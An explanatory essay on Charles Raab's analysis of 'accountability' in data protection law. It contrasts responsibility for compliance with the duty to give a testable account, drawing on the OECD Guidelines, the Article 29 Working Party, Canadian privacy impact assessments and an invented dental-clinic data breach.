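# Charles Raab on the meaning of accountability in data protection

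## The accountability principle and the two meanings Raab finds in it

Accountability is one of the basic principles of data protection, the body of law and policy that governs how organisations collect, use and share information about people. It has been in international guidelines since 1980 and is now in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In *The Meaning of ‘Accountability’ in the Information Privacy Context* (2012), the political scientist Charles Raab examined what regulators, companies and consultants meant by the word when they took it up with renewed interest around 2009. He found that they mostly meant responsibility for complying with the rules. He argued that the word also implies a duty to give an account, which means describing, explaining and justifying one's conduct to someone outside the organisation who can question that account.

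Raab is professor emeritus at the University of Edinburgh. His text is a chapter of *Managing Privacy through Accountability*, a collection edited by Guagnin, Hempel and colleagues. Its contributors included academics, the Berlin data protection commissioner and the chief privacy strategist of the software company Oracle. Raab draws his evidence from the wording of policy documents, and he aims to define "accountability" precisely enough to judge accountability schemes by the definition.

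The documents Raab discusses centre on the relations between three parties. The data controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The data subject is the person the data are about. The supervisory authority, or data protection authority, is the public regulator that enforces data protection law. A hospital that pays an outside firm to store its patient records is still the controller of those records, because the hospital decides what goes into them and what they are for.

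### Paragraph 14 of the OECD Guidelines

The principle goes back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. According to *The Evolving Privacy Landscape*, which the OECD wrote thirty years later, its members worried that heavier use of personal data threatened privacy and that restrictions on the flow of information threatened the world economy. In response, the OECD Council adopted the *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* on 23 September 1980 (Raab dates the document 1981). The Guidelines set out eight principles for national law. Seven deal with limits on collection, the quality of data, the purposes of collection, limits on use, security, openness and the rights of individuals. The eighth, in paragraph 14, makes the data controller "accountable for complying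 with measures which give effect to" the other seven.

The Guidelines do not define "accountable", as the OECD (2023) acknowledged in guidance on applying the principle. Paragraph 62 of the drafters' explanatory memorandum comes closest to a definition. The drafters reasoned that domestic law should make the controller accountable for following the rules because the controller decides about the data and benefits from the processing. The controller remains accountable even if it hires a service bureau to do the processing. The bureau's staff and other users of the data may also have to answer for their conduct, and a country may, for instance, direct sanctions for breaches of confidentiality at everyone who handles the information. Legal sanctions can support this accountability, or codes of conduct can establish it.

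Raab reads both paragraphs as using the term "more or less to mean responsibility and liability". Paragraph 62 supports this reading, since each step in it settles who carries a duty or who may face a penalty, and none requires the controller to give anyone information. Another passage in the memorandum, which Raab does not cite, also supports it. There the drafters listed the core ideas common to national privacy laws and described the one corresponding to accountability as identifying the "parties who are responsible for compliance".

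The OECD drafters placed controllers' duties to inform people under principles other than accountability. Under the openness principle, people should be able to find out readily what data exist, the main purposes of their use and who controls them. The individual participation principle gives people access to their own data, reasons if the controller refuses a request, and a chance to challenge the refusal. The expert group considered a wider right to reasons for any adverse decision based on personal data and received the idea "with sympathy", but left it out as too broad. Paragraph 14 covers compliance with all seven principles, so a controller that ignores these duties to inform also fails to be accountable in the OECD's sense. But the controller only has to give reasons for refusing a request, whereas Raab would want an account to cover how it has looked after the data in general.

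When the OECD revised the Guidelines in 2013, it kept the wording of paragraph 14 in the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* and added a separate part on putting the principle into practice.

The revival that Raab was responding to began in 2009. That year an international group of officials, business people and academics started meeting in Galway to work out what accountability requires, and the world's privacy commissioners put an accountability clause into their proposed international standards, the Madrid Resolution. In December the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of EU data protection regulators, proposed adding such a principle to EU law. Its *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010) explains that organisations too seldom turned legal principles into working internal measures, while personal data was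 growing in volume and value and breaches were becoming more damaging to the organisations that suffered them. It argues that data protection had to move "from 'theory to practice'". The regulators wanted to fix poor implementation, which helps to explain why they treated accountability mainly as a means of securing compliance.

### What people must do and what they must say

Raab's objection rests on the difference between responsibility and accountability. Responsibility is about who must do what, while accountability also covers what those people must say about what they do, to whom, when, and how. An organisation can assign every responsibility without deciding how anyone will account for their work.

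Raab's example is a Canadian policy on privacy impact assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which issues administrative policy for federal departments, introduced it on 2 May 2002. In such an assessment, a department works out how a programme will affect people's privacy and how to reduce the harm, ideally before the programme starts. Raab observes that the policy's "Accountability" section only makes senior officials and others responsible for carrying out the policy through a series of specific tasks. He calls this "a form of job description", which might help in deciding whom to reward or punish but leaves out what the officials must say about their work. He acknowledges that departments had to make summaries of the assessments available to the public.

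Companion documents from the same government follow the same pattern. An appendix to the Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Audit Guide* (2004) sets out the "accountabilities" of everyone involved. Deputy heads, the officials who run departments, have eight, which include deciding whether a programme needs an assessment, approving the assessment and promoting awareness of the policy. Only the last, making sure that summaries are available, concerns informing the public. The Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Guidelines* contain a questionnaire for federal programmes with ten questions on accountability. The first is whether somebody has responsibility for the assessment. Later ones cover custody of the data, contracts with third parties and performance reviews. None concerns what the department will tell the people whose data it holds.

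The policy as a whole, however, required more than its "Accountability" section did. Its opening statements, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reproduced in *Assessing the Privacy Impacts of Programs, Plans, and Policies* (2007), obliged institutions to tell Canadians why they were collecting personal information, how they would use it, how new ways of delivering services would affect privacy, and how they would resolve the problems. This is a duty to give an account to a named audience, with some prescribed content. According to the Secretariat's notice announcing the *Privacy Impact Assessment Policy (PIA)* (2002), departments also had to send each assessment to a second audience, the Privacy Commissioner, before the programme began. The deputy head kept "full discretion" over how to respond to the Commissioner's advice. Raab's example is therefore good evidence of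 how officials used the word "accountability", but weaker evidence of what they owed the public, because the drafters put the duty to explain in another part of the policy under another name.

In practice, departments performed the duty to explain badly. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada audited nine institutions in depth and asked 47 others to assess themselves. Only a minority of institutions regularly posted and updated the results of their assessments online, and the summaries they did post often failed to disclose how the new service would affect privacy. The auditors also found that some departments completed assessments long after a programme had started, or not at all. Before Raab's chapter came out, the Secretariat had replaced the policy with its *Directive on Privacy Impact Assessment*, which took effect on 1 April 2010.

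### Accountable for what, and to whom

Raab drew the theory behind the distinction from Richard Mulgan, a scholar of public administration. In his 2000 article *'Accountability': an ever-expanding concept?*, Mulgan traced how writers had extended the term well beyond its core sense, in which somebody calls an official to account for their actions. One of the extensions he examined is internal, covering the official's own behaviour and outlook.

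In Raab's summary, Mulgan distinguishes two kinds of accountability. Internal accountability, or responsibility, is the professionalism, conscience and personal morality that public servants bring to their work, especially where they have discretion. External accountability requires an outside person or body that investigates and assesses what an individual or organisation did or failed to do, and can impose sanctions.

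Mulgan admits that the two overlap. A junior official answers to a superior inside the organisation, but from the official's point of view the superior is an outsider. An external inquiry will also soon get to the professional judgments and personal motives that explain a decision. Mulgan still thinks a "sufficiently robust distinction" survives, because a person either has to account to somebody else or does not. In the Canadian scheme, when a deputy head reviews an assessment, the project manager who prepared it faces a kind of external scrutiny. To a citizen whose tax records the programme uses, however, the review is internal to the department. For Raab's purpose, the boundary around the organisation is the one that matters.

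Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria who also contributed to the 2012 book, had already applied Mulgan's point to data protection in a 2010 newsletter article. He wrote that accountability implies "a process of transparent interaction" in which an external body seeks answers and possibly has things put right. He also asked the question that Raab calls crucial: "accountability for what and to whom?" Paragraph 14 of the OECD Guidelines makes the controller accountable for complying with measures that give effect to the principles, but it doesn't say to whom. Paragraph 62 mentions legal sanctions, which suggests a court or a regulator, but the OECD drafters left each country to choose between a special supervisory body and its existing courts and public authorities.

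Raab cautiously suggests that "we may want to use" the external sense in privacy protection, for two reasons. First, he thinks it better fits the position of data controllers, who deal with data subjects, regulators and the general public, all of them outside the organisation. Second, it draws attention to the procedures and materials of accountability, especially the account itself, which is overlooked if accountability is a matter of good character and clear lines of command. The internal virtues still matter, and a conscientious records clerk may do more for patients' privacy than any published report. But patients are outside the clerk's chain of command, and they cannot tell a conscientious clerk from a careless one unless somebody gives them an account.

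### The Working Party's three paragraphs

Raab's most telling evidence is the passage on terminology in the Article 29 Working Party's Opinion, because the Working Party saw the distinction and then moved away from it. In paragraph 21 it observed that "accountability" comes from the "Anglo-Saxon world", where people broadly share an understanding of the term even though it is hard to define. It wrote that the emphasis is "on showing how responsibility is exercised and making this verifiable". It held that good governance needs both accountability and responsibility, and that trust can develop only when an organisation demonstrates that its responsibility works in practice. So far this is close to Raab's view, because it separates conduct from the act of showing that conduct to someone who can check it.

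In paragraph 22, the Working Party noted that "accountability" has no easy equivalent in most other European languages, so readers in different countries might interpret it differently, and the law would lose its uniformity. It listed some possible translations: "reinforced responsibility", "assurance", "reliability", "trustworthiness" and the French *obligation de rendre des comptes*. It added that one might also take the word to refer to the implementation of data protection principles. Only the French phrase, literally an obligation to render accounts, names the activity Raab cares about.

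In paragraph 23 the Working Party concluded that it would focus on measures to ensure compliance, and that readers should take "accountability" in the meaning used in the Opinion. Raab quotes the passage up to this point and judges that the Working Party began with some sensitivity to the distinctions "only to give up the attempt at refinement".

The words Raab left out bear on that charge. In them, the Article 29 Working Party said that its usage did not rule out finding a better term. It added that the Opinion "pragmatically focuses on the measures that need to be taken" and not on the concept. The Working Party had therefore openly chosen the approach that Raab presents as a lapse. The choice had some merit, because the Working Party was advising on a law that had to work in many languages, and a list of measures, such as training staff, keeping an inventory of processing and handling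 complaints, is easier to translate than a contested English noun. The Working Party also considered the public, writing in paragraph 48 that transparency towards data subjects contributes to accountability. Its examples were privacy policies on the internet, openness about complaints procedures, and annual reports.

The Working Party's point about translation answers Raab only in part. Difficulty in translating a word is a good reason not to base a law on it, but it doesn't justify preferring one of the word's meanings, as the Working Party did. "Showing" and "making verifiable" in paragraph 21 had become "measures" that "ensure compliance" by paragraph 23. Its own French example proves that the other meaning could be translated. A list of measures also presupposes some idea of what the measures are for. In paragraph 20, just before the passage on terminology, the Working Party had taken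 its examples of accountability outside data protection from corporate compliance programmes in financial services and competition law. Somebody who began from the duty to answer to others might have chosen company reports to shareholders or ministers answering to a parliament. The Working Party's pragmatic focus therefore still relied on a concept of accountability, the same one Raab had found in the OECD text.

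The fuller sense remained part of official thinking. When the OECD explained the term in 2023, it quoted the Working Party's sentence about showing and verifying, but not paragraph 23. It described a consensus that accountability combines taking responsibility with some means to demonstrate this to others, or to "answer, verify, or make visible".

### Compliance as part of the account

Raab writes that actions "must be considered part of an account", and his example is compliance with data protection rules, so he should not be read as an opponent of compliance programmes. People sometimes experience an organisation's conduct directly and infer its motives or policies from it, but they may be wrong, since what they experienced may have been an unintended result. The account must "also, and essentially" describe and explain the conduct. Raab therefore considers the Canadian list of duties possibly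 useful but "insufficient".

The two senses depend on each other. Without assigned duties, there would be little to give an account of and no standard for judging it. Suppose one department carries out a careful privacy assessment and acts on every finding, but tells nobody outside. It has met its responsibilities, but citizens cannot tell this from its silence. Suppose another department publishes a fluent summary of an assessment it never properly made. It has given an account of work it did not do, and it will get away with this as long as nobody can check what it says.

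## What an account is, and three strengths of accountability

Raab uses the idea of stewardship to explain why a data controller owes anyone an account. He takes it from Andrew Gray and William Jenkins, who used it in a 1985 book on the administration of British government. A principal entrusts a responsibility to a steward, who must then present an account of how he or she carried it out. Gray and Jenkins add what they call a third party, the codes that bind the other two. A code is "a system of signals, meanings and customs" that determines what the steward has to do and the terms in which the two sides present and judge the account. Some codes are written, such as the rules for solicitors who hold clients' money, but most are implicit. When a neighbour agrees to water someone's plants, both understand without saying so that forgetting is a poor excuse for letting them die.

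Raab applies this to data controllers. He regards them as stewards of people's data, "perhaps all the more" so when nobody entrusted the data to them, as often happens. For example, a credit reference agency uses lenders' reports to build files on people who may never have dealt with it.

This extension fits poorly with the definition it starts from. Gray and Jenkins's steward answers to "those entrusting those responsibilities", but the person in the credit file entrusted nothing. Under a strict reading of the definition, the agency's principals are the lenders, and it owes its account to them. Raab does not explain how a duty that rests on entrusting can grow stronger where nobody entrusted anything.

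But his conclusion can be supported in another way. Mark Bovens points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that those who hold someone to account often are not principals. An official must answer to a court, for example, even though the court has delegated nothing to the official. Raab later describes the audience as people whom the organisation acts upon and for whom its conduct has consequences, which fits the person in the credit file. He also observes that most of what a steward does is invisible to the principal. Someone whose data came by another route may know even less than someone who filled in a form, perhaps not even the controller's name. Such people therefore do need an account "all the more", even if the duty to give one cannot come from entrusting. But a principal normally chooses the steward and has some say in the code. The person in the credit file can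 do neither, so the code has to come from the law or from the agency itself.

### Reporting, questioning and sanctions

In the abstract of his chapter, Raab calls accounts "stories about information stewardship". He doesn't mean that they are fictions. A story here is anything an organisation tells others about its conduct, in words, figures or pictures. He distinguishes three definitions of accountability by what the audience can do with the story, and each includes the one before it:

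1. On the weak definition, the organisation must report back on its actions.
2. On the stronger definition, the audience can also interrogate the report and produce accounts of its own.
3. On the strongest definition, sanctions can also follow where there is general agreement that the organisation has "given a bad account of itself".

An organisation can give a bad account of itself through its "inactions" or by producing an unsatisfactory account. Raab presumably meant to include wrongful actions too, since otherwise the first category would not cover a company that secretly sold its customers' data.

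The part of the chapter that contains these definitions draws on "Social Explanation and Political Accountability: Two Related Problems with a Single Solution", a paper that Raab, Andrew McPherson and David Raffe gave to the British Educational Research Association in Leeds in September 1978. They never published the paper, but reworked some of it for a chapter of *Reconstructions of Secondary Education*, a 1983 book on schooling since the war. Raab restates the parallel in the paper's title by saying that explaining society and holding the powerful to account ideally depend on the same conditions, "reasoned scepticism" and agreement about what evidence to admit. This origin helps explain why the stronger definition gives the audience more than a right to ask questions. Social scientists test an explanation by seeing whether a different one fits the same data better, and Raab wants the audience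 for an account to be able to do the same.

Raab refers readers to Bovens for a similar analysis. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum", his word for the audience. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires all of these. A company that only publishes a report is accountable in Raab's weak sense, but on Bovens's definition it is just providing information. The possibility of a sanction distinguishes accountability from providing information, even if nobody imposes one. Bovens prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people even though they cannot punish anyone, and because bad publicity can be penalty enough.

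The two also differ over rival accounts. Bovens's definition lets the forum question whether the actor's information is adequate, but does not require that the forum be able to give a different account. That ability matters most when every figure in the official account is correct but the organisation chose the wrong things to count.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the same three steps, holds that answering, debate and sanctions need not vary together, which casts doubt on the idea of a ladder. A regulator might fine a company after reading one page and asking nothing. Raab's scheme has no place for sanctions without questioning, so it works better as a standard for judging arrangements than as a classification of existing ones.

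### The company's annual report

Raab uses a company's annual report to its shareholders to illustrate the difference between doing something and giving an account of it. In the report, the company tells shareholders what it made and sold, how much profit it earned, whether it fulfilled its hiring policy and why it moved a factory.

Independent auditors have checked the report's financial pages against accounting standards. People negotiated those standards over time, so even audited figures might be only one possible account of the money, but somebody outside the company has scrutinised them. No auditor vouches for the rest of the report. The report informs its readers, but it may also be a "tall story" that keeps investors confident and the share price up. Glossy photographs of the executives, with the right mix of genders and ethnic groups, help to do this without making any claim that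 a reader could check.

Bovens's definition of account-giving excludes mere propaganda. Raab treats information and propaganda as mixed in the same document, which seems closer to how organisations write. Readers then have the harder task of separating the two.

Raab then lists what his imaginary company might have left out. It had a damaging labour dispute, a boardroom quarrel let it drift for three months, and poor tenders lost it valuable contracts. The factory's move put people out of work in the town it left, and several female Asian employees resigned after the company passed them over for promotion. Readers who learn of these things might think worse of the company both because they happened and because it kept quiet about them. These two reasons correspond to the two ways of giving a bad account of oneself. No audit of the published figures would have revealed the resignations, so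 a reader could learn of them only from someone with another source of information.

### An invented data breach

In this invented case, a chain of dental clinics called Larkfield keeps the records of 400,000 patients on one server. In January the software's maker releases a patch for a known flaw. In March an intruder uses the flaw to copy 12,000 records. Larkfield installs the patch in April.

In May Larkfield posts a notice on its website telling patients that an attack affected 3 per cent of them and that it has since repaired the server. This satisfies the weak definition of accountability, under which Larkfield only has to report back. If a patient phones to ask when the repair became available, Larkfield doesn't have to answer under this definition.

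Under the stronger definition, Larkfield has to answer and let patients see enough evidence to make up their own minds. One patient, a security engineer, goes through the maintenance records with a journalist. They publish a different account, in which the repair had been available for two months before the intruder arrived and Larkfield took three months to install it. They also find that the intruder could have opened all 400,000 records. The numbers in Larkfield's notice were all correct, but it had counted patients as "affected" only if the intruder copied their files.

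Under the strongest definition, Larkfield may have to pay a fine or compensation, or its director may lose their job. It could face these penalties for its inaction in leaving the server unrepaired, and separately for a notice that used a true percentage to hide the delay. If Larkfield had installed the repair in January and the intruder had used a flaw that nobody knew about, only the notice would count against it. Even with a frank notice, it would still have to answer for the three-month delay.

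### What an audience needs in order to test an account

Most real audiences would not manage what Larkfield's patients did. Raab gives several possible reasons. The organisation may show them only results, such as the bottom line of a balance sheet, and withhold the raw data behind them. They may lack the skill to analyse the data, or have no other source of information. A free press helps because it can break the organisation's monopoly on the facts and their interpretation.

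Even an audience with access and skill is limited by the categories an account uses. As long as "affected" means "copied", anyone who checks Larkfield's arithmetic will arrive at 3 per cent. Raab therefore holds that the audience must be able to redefine the terms of the account, propose another interpretation, and support it with evidence from elsewhere. The audience must also defend its own version by the same rules. Patients who want to count all 400,000 would have to explain why a person whose file nobody opened has suffered a breach.

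Raab makes the same point about politics. Governments tell voters that growth is up and unemployment is down. Voters need not take this on trust if everyone can use reliable public statistics to test a different account. The government then also has to account for how people agreed on what "unemployment" or "debt" means.

Raab therefore concludes that the audience "must somehow be involved" in producing the account as well as receiving it, but he does not say how. For example, Larkfield might agree with a patients' group in advance what a breach notice will count and which records it will release. This would prevent the problem of "affected". But people who have helped to draft an account may be slower to criticize it, so some of the questioners would need to stay out of the drafting.

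### Theatre and science

Raab offers two models of what happens between an organisation and its audience. One is theatrical and comes from Gray and Jenkins, who draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's analysis of how people present themselves in everyday encounters. Actors and spectators can collude to keep a performance going, and according to Gray and Jenkins the same suspension of disbelief occurs in government. An unhappy audience may then signal subtly that the stewards should do better, without openly disputing what they say. Customers do something similar when they read that a company "takes privacy seriously", do not believe it and keep shopping there.

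The other model is scientific dispute, in which an account is like a theory. It rests on data and can be tested, sceptics look for other explanations of the same facts, and there are procedures for settling disputes between rival versions. Raab finds an "uncanny resemblance" between this and accountability in political life.

Raab leaves readers free to choose either model or combine them. However, the theatrical model mainly describes how accounts come to be accepted, while the scientific one sets out how they should be tested. Larkfield's notice would probably succeed as theatre, because most patients want to keep their dentist and avoid a quarrel. That explains their silence but gives no reason to think the notice is adequate. Judging its adequacy requires the scientific model, which includes Raab's demands for raw data, rival explanations and common rules of evidence.

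### Honest accounts of bad conduct

In later work Raab connected accountability with ethics. Raab (2017), in *Information Privacy*, written in September 2016, looked critically at the ethical approaches organisations were developing while trying to comply with data protection law, and argued for taking neglected dimensions of accountability more seriously. Bennett and Raab (2018), in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"*, called the accountability measures the OECD added in 2013 "valuable" but thought it debatable how close they came to the core meaning of accountability. They also wondered whether the new ethical language would last or was just the current fashion.

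In her 2026 University of Edinburgh lecture *Information Privacy, Accountability and Ethics*, Cristina Adriana Alexandru judges a controller's treatment of data separately from its account, or "story", of that treatment. She developed the lecture from a presentation by Raab, so the ideas are partly his, though the wording may not be. A good story is truthful, free of secrecy and spin, and willing to admit error. But if the conduct is ethically dubious, "stories cannot launder it". A controller that openly admits that it failed to protect people's privacy has told a good story, but it has behaved well in substance only if it then improves.

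The 2012 chapter already implied this, since it allowed sanctions for both the conduct and the account. The lecture also warns that confession can be a means of persuasion. Alexandru lists reasons why people might accept a controller's explanation regardless of its merits: they may be gullible or ill-informed, have no way to evaluate it, want the goods or services, or live in a culture that readily forgives ethical failure. An audience's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an account was good.

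### Dialogue, attention and secrecy

Raab thinks "dialogue" is a suitable way to look at accountability, but acknowledges Mulgan's reservations. Mulgan objects to stretching the word "accountability" to cover democratic discussion between citizens, where nobody is calling anybody to account, because the wider use may weaken the importance of external scrutiny. Others have more faith in dialogue. Roberts (2002), in *Keeping Public Officials Accountable through Dialogue*, examined the claim that dialogue could hold officials to account without the drawbacks of existing mechanisms.

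Mulgan's objection mostly doesn't apply to the dialogue Raab describes, because the roles in it are unequal. Officials "answer, explain and justify", and the people holding them to account question and criticise. The objection applies more strongly to the lecture, in which Alexandru asks for a genuine, "equality-based relationship" between the controller and its audience. Larkfield and its patients can treat each other with equal courtesy, but Larkfield has the server logs. If both sides have the same duty to explain themselves, the side with the information benefits. It is reasonable to ask for equal respect and equal access to evidence, but the duty to answer should stay with the controller.

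Many people will never take part in any form of dialogue. Raab concedes that testing an account "might just be too boring". But an account can affect conduct even if few people read it. Bovens describes how school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Bovens does not show that this change in attitude improved the schools. He also doubts whether reporting to the public in this way amounts to full accountability, since the public often has no means of passing judgement or imposing sanctions. In data protection, regulators and auditors usually stand in for the public.

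Confidentiality is a harder problem, and Raab doesn't discuss it in this connection. His examples of testable evidence are company accounts and economic statistics, which a company or government can often publish without exposing anyone, but a data controller's raw data are other people's personal data. Larkfield's logs contain patients' names, so a patient who checked the figure of 12,000 against the copied files would commit a second breach. A full description of the server's defences could also help another intruder.

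Larkfield can publish some of the evidence without endangering anyone, including the date it installed the repair and its definition of "affected", the two facts that changed the story. It can show the logs to an examiner bound to secrecy, as a company shows its auditors ledgers that shareholders never see. Patients then have to trust the examiner. Raab's stronger definition therefore needs a limit he did not include, under which the public gets the methods, categories and dates, and someone else inspects the records.

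Under the strongest definition, sanctions depend on "general agreement" that the organisation has given a bad account of itself, but Raab does not say who has to agree, how many of them, or whether the organisation has a vote. He mentions procedures for resolving disputes between accounts but says he has no time to develop this part of the argument. The parallel with science is little help, because scientists can leave a question open for decades, while patients who want compensation need a decision. Bovens avoids the difficulty by letting the forum judge. A court can rule against Larkfield whether or not the public agrees, although this takes the decision away from the wider audience that Raab wanted to empower.

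The 1978 conditions that Raab adopted may suggest a partial answer, because they require the parties to agree on what counts as evidence, which is easier than agreeing on a verdict. Larkfield and its patients could agree in advance that the maintenance records are authoritative. If they still disagreed about whether three months was too long to leave the server unrepaired, somebody would have to decide.

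## How the Working Party's proposal and the industry project measure up

Raab meant his analysis of accounts as a "yardstick", and he applied it to two schemes that were still taking shape. One was a new legal duty for data controllers that the EU's data protection regulators had drafted. The other was the Accountability Project, a series of expert meetings and papers that began in 2009, run by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton and Williams.

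### A draft article of two paragraphs

The Article 29 Working Party wanted to move data protection from theory to practice, and it drafted a short article. The first paragraph requires the controller to take appropriate and effective measures to ensure that it complies with the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The second requires the controller to demonstrate this "to the supervisory authority on its request". The article is headed "Implementation of data protection principles" and doesn't contain the word "accountability".

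The regulators deliberately left the measures out of the article, because a city hall and a small internet business need different ones. Paragraph 41 of their Opinion gives ten examples, including staff training, inventories, complaints procedures, reviews of each new use of data before it starts, and procedures for security breaches. The last example is verification, perhaps by audit, that the other measures do "not only exist on paper".

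Under paragraph 38 of the Working Party's proposal, a good compliance programme does not shield a company from enforcement. A controller may adopt all the right measures, check them and still break the law, so having them creates no legal presumption of compliance. The authority may take them into account only when it sets a penalty. Raab does not mention this safeguard, although it serves his purpose by separating what a controller did from the evidence of its good intentions.

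The regulators also gave some independent force to the duty to demonstrate compliance. Under paragraph 60, an authority that asks for information and does not get it has "an immediate cause of action", whether or not the controller broke any other rule. If Larkfield, the invented chain of dental clinics, refused to show the authority its maintenance records, the authority could penalise it for the refusal alone. Raab's strongest definition similarly allows sanctions for a bad account as well as for bad conduct. The draft article therefore did better on accountability to the regulator than Raab's comments suggest.

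### Relieving people of the job of policing companies

The Accountability Project brought staff of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle together with regulators from several countries, academics and the campaign group Privacy International. The law firm Hunton described the Centre as the "principal drafter" of the first paper, and being listed as a participant did not imply endorsement of it. The project can fairly be called an industry project, although regulators took part throughout.

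That first paper, which came out of the Galway phase, was *Data Protection Accountability* by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2009). Its best argument concerns the American consumer. Much US law relies on companies to publish privacy policies and on individuals to read them and choose. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives people about its practices, but otherwise individuals are left "policing the marketplace for privacy". Nobody can do that for every bank, shop and website, each with its own suppliers. The Centre therefore wanted to shift the main responsibility to organisations, which would have to use data responsibly whether or not anyone had consented. Microsoft made a similar case in *Peter Cullen on Privacy Accountability*, adding that the distinction between primary and secondary uses breaks down when many organisations use the same information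 for dozens of purposes.

The Centre set out five "essential elements" of an accountable organisation:

1. It commits itself to accountability and adopts internal policies that match outside criteria, such as the law.
2. It puts the policies into effect with tools, training and education.
3. It monitors itself and has outsiders verify the results.
4. It is transparent and lets individuals participate.
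5. It provides remedies and submits to external enforcement.

In the Paris phase the Centre followed this with *Demonstrating and Measuring Accountability* (2010), which lists nine "fundamentals" for regulators to measure. They are written policies, executive oversight, staffing, staff education, risk assessment, periodic review of the whole programme, handling of complaints and breaches, internal discipline, and redress. Each organisation would decide which it needed, given its business, its data and the risks to individuals. The Centre expected this flexibility to save companies money on formalities, such as notifying regulators of minor changes, and to free regulators to pursue irresponsible companies.

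The shift of responsibility was less new in Europe. The Working Party pointed out that the Directive already made the controller responsible for ensuring that the principles on data quality were followed. In *International privacy standards*, Bennett (2010) quoted the Centre's phrase about shifting responsibility in June 2010 and was not persuaded that it offered a new solution. He thought accountability was already "within the very fibre of information privacy policy" and that the real issue was what it meant in practice. In *The Accountability Approach to Privacy and Data Protection*, Bennett (2012) repeated that at one level "there is nothing new".

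### Who receives the demonstration

The world's privacy commissioners included the public most clearly. In *The Madrid Resolution* (2009), the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners required organisations to have internal mechanisms for demonstrating their compliance "both to data subjects and to the supervisory authorities". But the standards were only advisory, as the law firm Hunton noted in *Observations on Standards Document Adopted by 31st International Conference of Data Protection*.

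Less than four weeks later, EU regulators proposed a duty that was also broad in its wording. *The Future of Privacy* (2009), a joint paper by the Article 29 Working Party and the regulators' group on police and justice, proposed that controllers be able to demonstrate compliance to "external stakeholders, including national DPAs" (data protection authorities). That could include customers or journalists. In its July 2010 Opinion, the Working Party proposed that controllers demonstrate compliance only to the authority, and only when it asked. The Working Party quoted its earlier wording in the Opinion's first footnote but did not explain why it had dropped the other stakeholders. Perhaps it thought that a duty to prove compliance to anybody who asked would be unworkable, but it could still have added a lighter duty, such as publishing a summary.

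The Centre wrote in the Paris paper that organisations "may be accountable" to individuals, regulators and business partners, but it offered individuals less than this list suggests. Individuals expect an organisation to keep their data secure and to handle it as the law and its privacy policy require. The passage does not mention anything the organisation must tell them, although the Centre wrote that suppliers "need adequate information" about the data and the obligations attached to it. In the preface, the organisation makes its demonstration to regulators. Martin Abrams, the Centre's executive director, had gone further in November 2009 when, according to Hunton, he said that an organisation must answer to regulators and individuals for how well its processes work. The Paris paper does not set out how an organisation would answer to individuals.

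### A demonstration of what?

Raab counted the word "demonstrate" 19 times in the 17 substantive pages of the Galway paper and 30 times in the 10 pages of the Paris paper. His counts are right, and the rate rose from about one use per page to three. Frequent use does not make a word empty, so his case depends on his further claim that the Centre never explained what a demonstration would contain. The Galway paper covers what a demonstration should prove, such as the organisation's commitment and its capacity to protect data. Raab could not find an explanation of what the organisation would produce to prove these things, or in what terms.

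He also found no set form or time for giving an account. A company reports to its shareholders every year in a format they know, but a data controller has no "conventional and routine ways" of reporting. The Centre saw the lack of a timetable as a strength, because accountability "does not wait for a system failure" and the organisation must be ready whenever the proper authorities ask. This suits an inspector, who can choose when to ask, but Larkfield's patients cannot demand an account and would get more from an annual report.

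Raab complains that the commissioners did not specify in the Madrid Resolution what a demonstration must consist of, how an organisation should communicate it, or what its "dialogic afterlife" would be, meaning the debate that should follow. He is a little harsh on the last point, because the Madrid Resolution provides for authorities that can deal with people's claims and for direct recourse to the courts. It also makes an organisation that processes data unlawfully liable for the damage unless the organisation can demonstrate that the damage is not attributable to it. A court would hear both that demonstration and the injured person's challenge to it. But this helps only people who have suffered damage and know whom to sue.

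The Working Party was more specific about content than the Centre. It suggested that a controller with a simple staff directory could meet its duty with the notices it gave to employees and a description of basic security. A controller using a new biometric device might have to show that it had carried out a privacy impact assessment and regularly trained its staff. This evidence gives the authority something to examine, but it mostly proves that measures exist. For example, a training record does not show why an employer needed all its employees' fingerprints.

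Raab allows one partial exception, the Project's fundamental on risk assessment. Here the Centre wanted an organisation to show which criteria it used to analyse risk, why they suited the data, how it decided what to do, and whether its response worked. Larkfield would have to explain how it rated the known flaw in its server and why it waited three months to fix it. Such an explanation is much closer to an account in Raab's sense, because it includes reasons that someone could dispute. The Centre did not ask for equally thorough explanations of staffing or internal discipline.

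### What the public would learn

Paragraph 48 of the Opinion mentions annual reports in its remarks on transparency. A yearly report on data protection would meet Raab's objection about timing and could describe what the controller had done, but paragraph 48 is commentary, and the draft article does not require such a report. Two of the ten measures in paragraph 41 mention data subjects. Written policies should be available to them, and procedures for requests to see, correct or delete data should be transparent to them. People would learn from these what rules the controller had set itself, but not whether it had kept them.

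The Project's best reply is its fourth element. The Centre wanted organisations to explain their practices in a prominent privacy notice, perhaps with icons or videos. It also wanted people to be able to see the data, or types of data, that an organisation collects about them, correct mistakes and sometimes stop the collection. This access gives people their own evidence, which they could use to contest a company's account. But it does not cover the company's general conduct. A Larkfield patient could correct the address in her file without learning how long the server had gone unrepaired. The element is also less prominent in the later paper. None of the nine fundamentals is devoted to transparency towards individuals, although organisations must communicate their policies to them, hear their complaints and offer redress.

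### Proxies and tailoring

Raab accepts that specialists will usually have to examine accounts on the public's behalf, because the field is technical. The Paris paper describes a possible process in which an organisation certifies that it meets the requirements, and an authority or a recognised private agent reviews its filing and accepts the certification. The reviewer later carries out spot checks and resolves complaints. Raab considers this arrangement "far from what should be required" because the organisation tells its story to the agent and may even certify itself.

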